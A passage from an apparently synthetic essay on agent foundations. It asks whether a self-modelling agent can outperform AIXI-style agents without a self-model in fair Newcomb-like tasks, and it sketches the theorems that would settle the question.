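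Yudkowsky and Soares consider this comparison unfair and think that B should have to act differently from a copy of B. Both agents would then get 0, and the reversal would disappear. They say they do not know how to convert every unfair task into a suitable counterpart. Giving simpler environments more weight helps somewhat. An environment that opposes A in many situations has to include something equivalent to A's program, and if that takes 100 bits, the environment's weight falls by a factor of about 10^30. However, a reference machine with A built in would restore that weight.

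Self-knowledge could also be a disadvantage in fair tasks if it takes time. Suppose that checking for copies lowers A's score by 0.05 in every task. If the two tasks that simulate the player have equal weight, A is ahead only if together they make up more than about 8.3% of the total. At 20%, A would lead by 0.07. At 1%, B would lead by about 0.04. The dispute about real-life Newcomb problems can therefore be framed as a question about how common they are, since a bounded agent's best design may depend on that.

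Other players can also make an ability a disadvantage. A participant in the discussion *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* accepts that greater predictive power can harm an agent, because in some games other players have a reason to eliminate anyone who exceeds a certain level of rationality.

### What theorem would decide the matter?

The toy example compares one agent with a damaged version of itself. The claim that better prediction and planning cannot make up for AIXI's missing self-model is much stronger. To test it mathematically, someone would first have to choose a family of reasonable reference machines and a broad class of fair tasks in which the environment may simulate the player but has no particular agent's program built in. Let W_U(π) be the average reward of agent π over these tasks, weighted by machine U.

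The class of agents without a self-model also needs a definition. A natural choice is agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses take the agent's own actions as inputs from outside. Their starting weights must come from the same family of reasonable machines. For any computable policy that keeps earning some reward, there is a universal machine that makes AIXI follow it. Without the restriction, a designer could therefore copy a self-modelling agent's behaviour into AIXI's starting weights, which would make the comparison meaningless. The same restriction should apply to the self-modelling agent. Meulemans and colleagues note that starting weights can make an agent almost certain in advance that both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma follow the same policy.

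A theorem that vindicated the claim would say that there is a self-modelling agent π with a limited computing budget, and a fixed gap δ greater than 0, such that

$$W_U(\pi)-W_U(\sigma)\ge\delta$$

for every reasonable machine U and every agent σ without a self-model, however large σ's budget is. The agent σ could be far better at every ordinary task. Both agents would have to count the consequences of a choice in the same way, so that the gap could not come from a difference in decision theory.

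A theorem that refuted the claim would say that for every self-modelling agent π, and every margin ε greater than 0, there is an agent σ without a self-model such that

$$W_U(\sigma)\ge W_U(\pi)-\varepsilon$$

for every reasonable machine U, with σ needing only moderately more computing time and experience than π. A self-model would then be one way of organising prediction and planning, and a designer could do without it at a modest cost.

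Some small results point towards refutation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that wrongly thinks its opponent copies its moves can learn to cooperate under the same conditions as one that knows the opponent is its twin. A proof of the claim is more likely to come from first meetings, where an agent has no record to learn from and has to infer the connection between its move and its opponent's from a description.

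Both theorems could also be false. An agent without a self-model might always be able to match one that has it, but only with exponentially more computing time or experience. A self-model would then be valuable for every real agent but unnecessary for an ideal one. Or which agent is better might depend on which reasonable reference machine is used, and then the question would have no answer until someone justified a particular choice of tasks.
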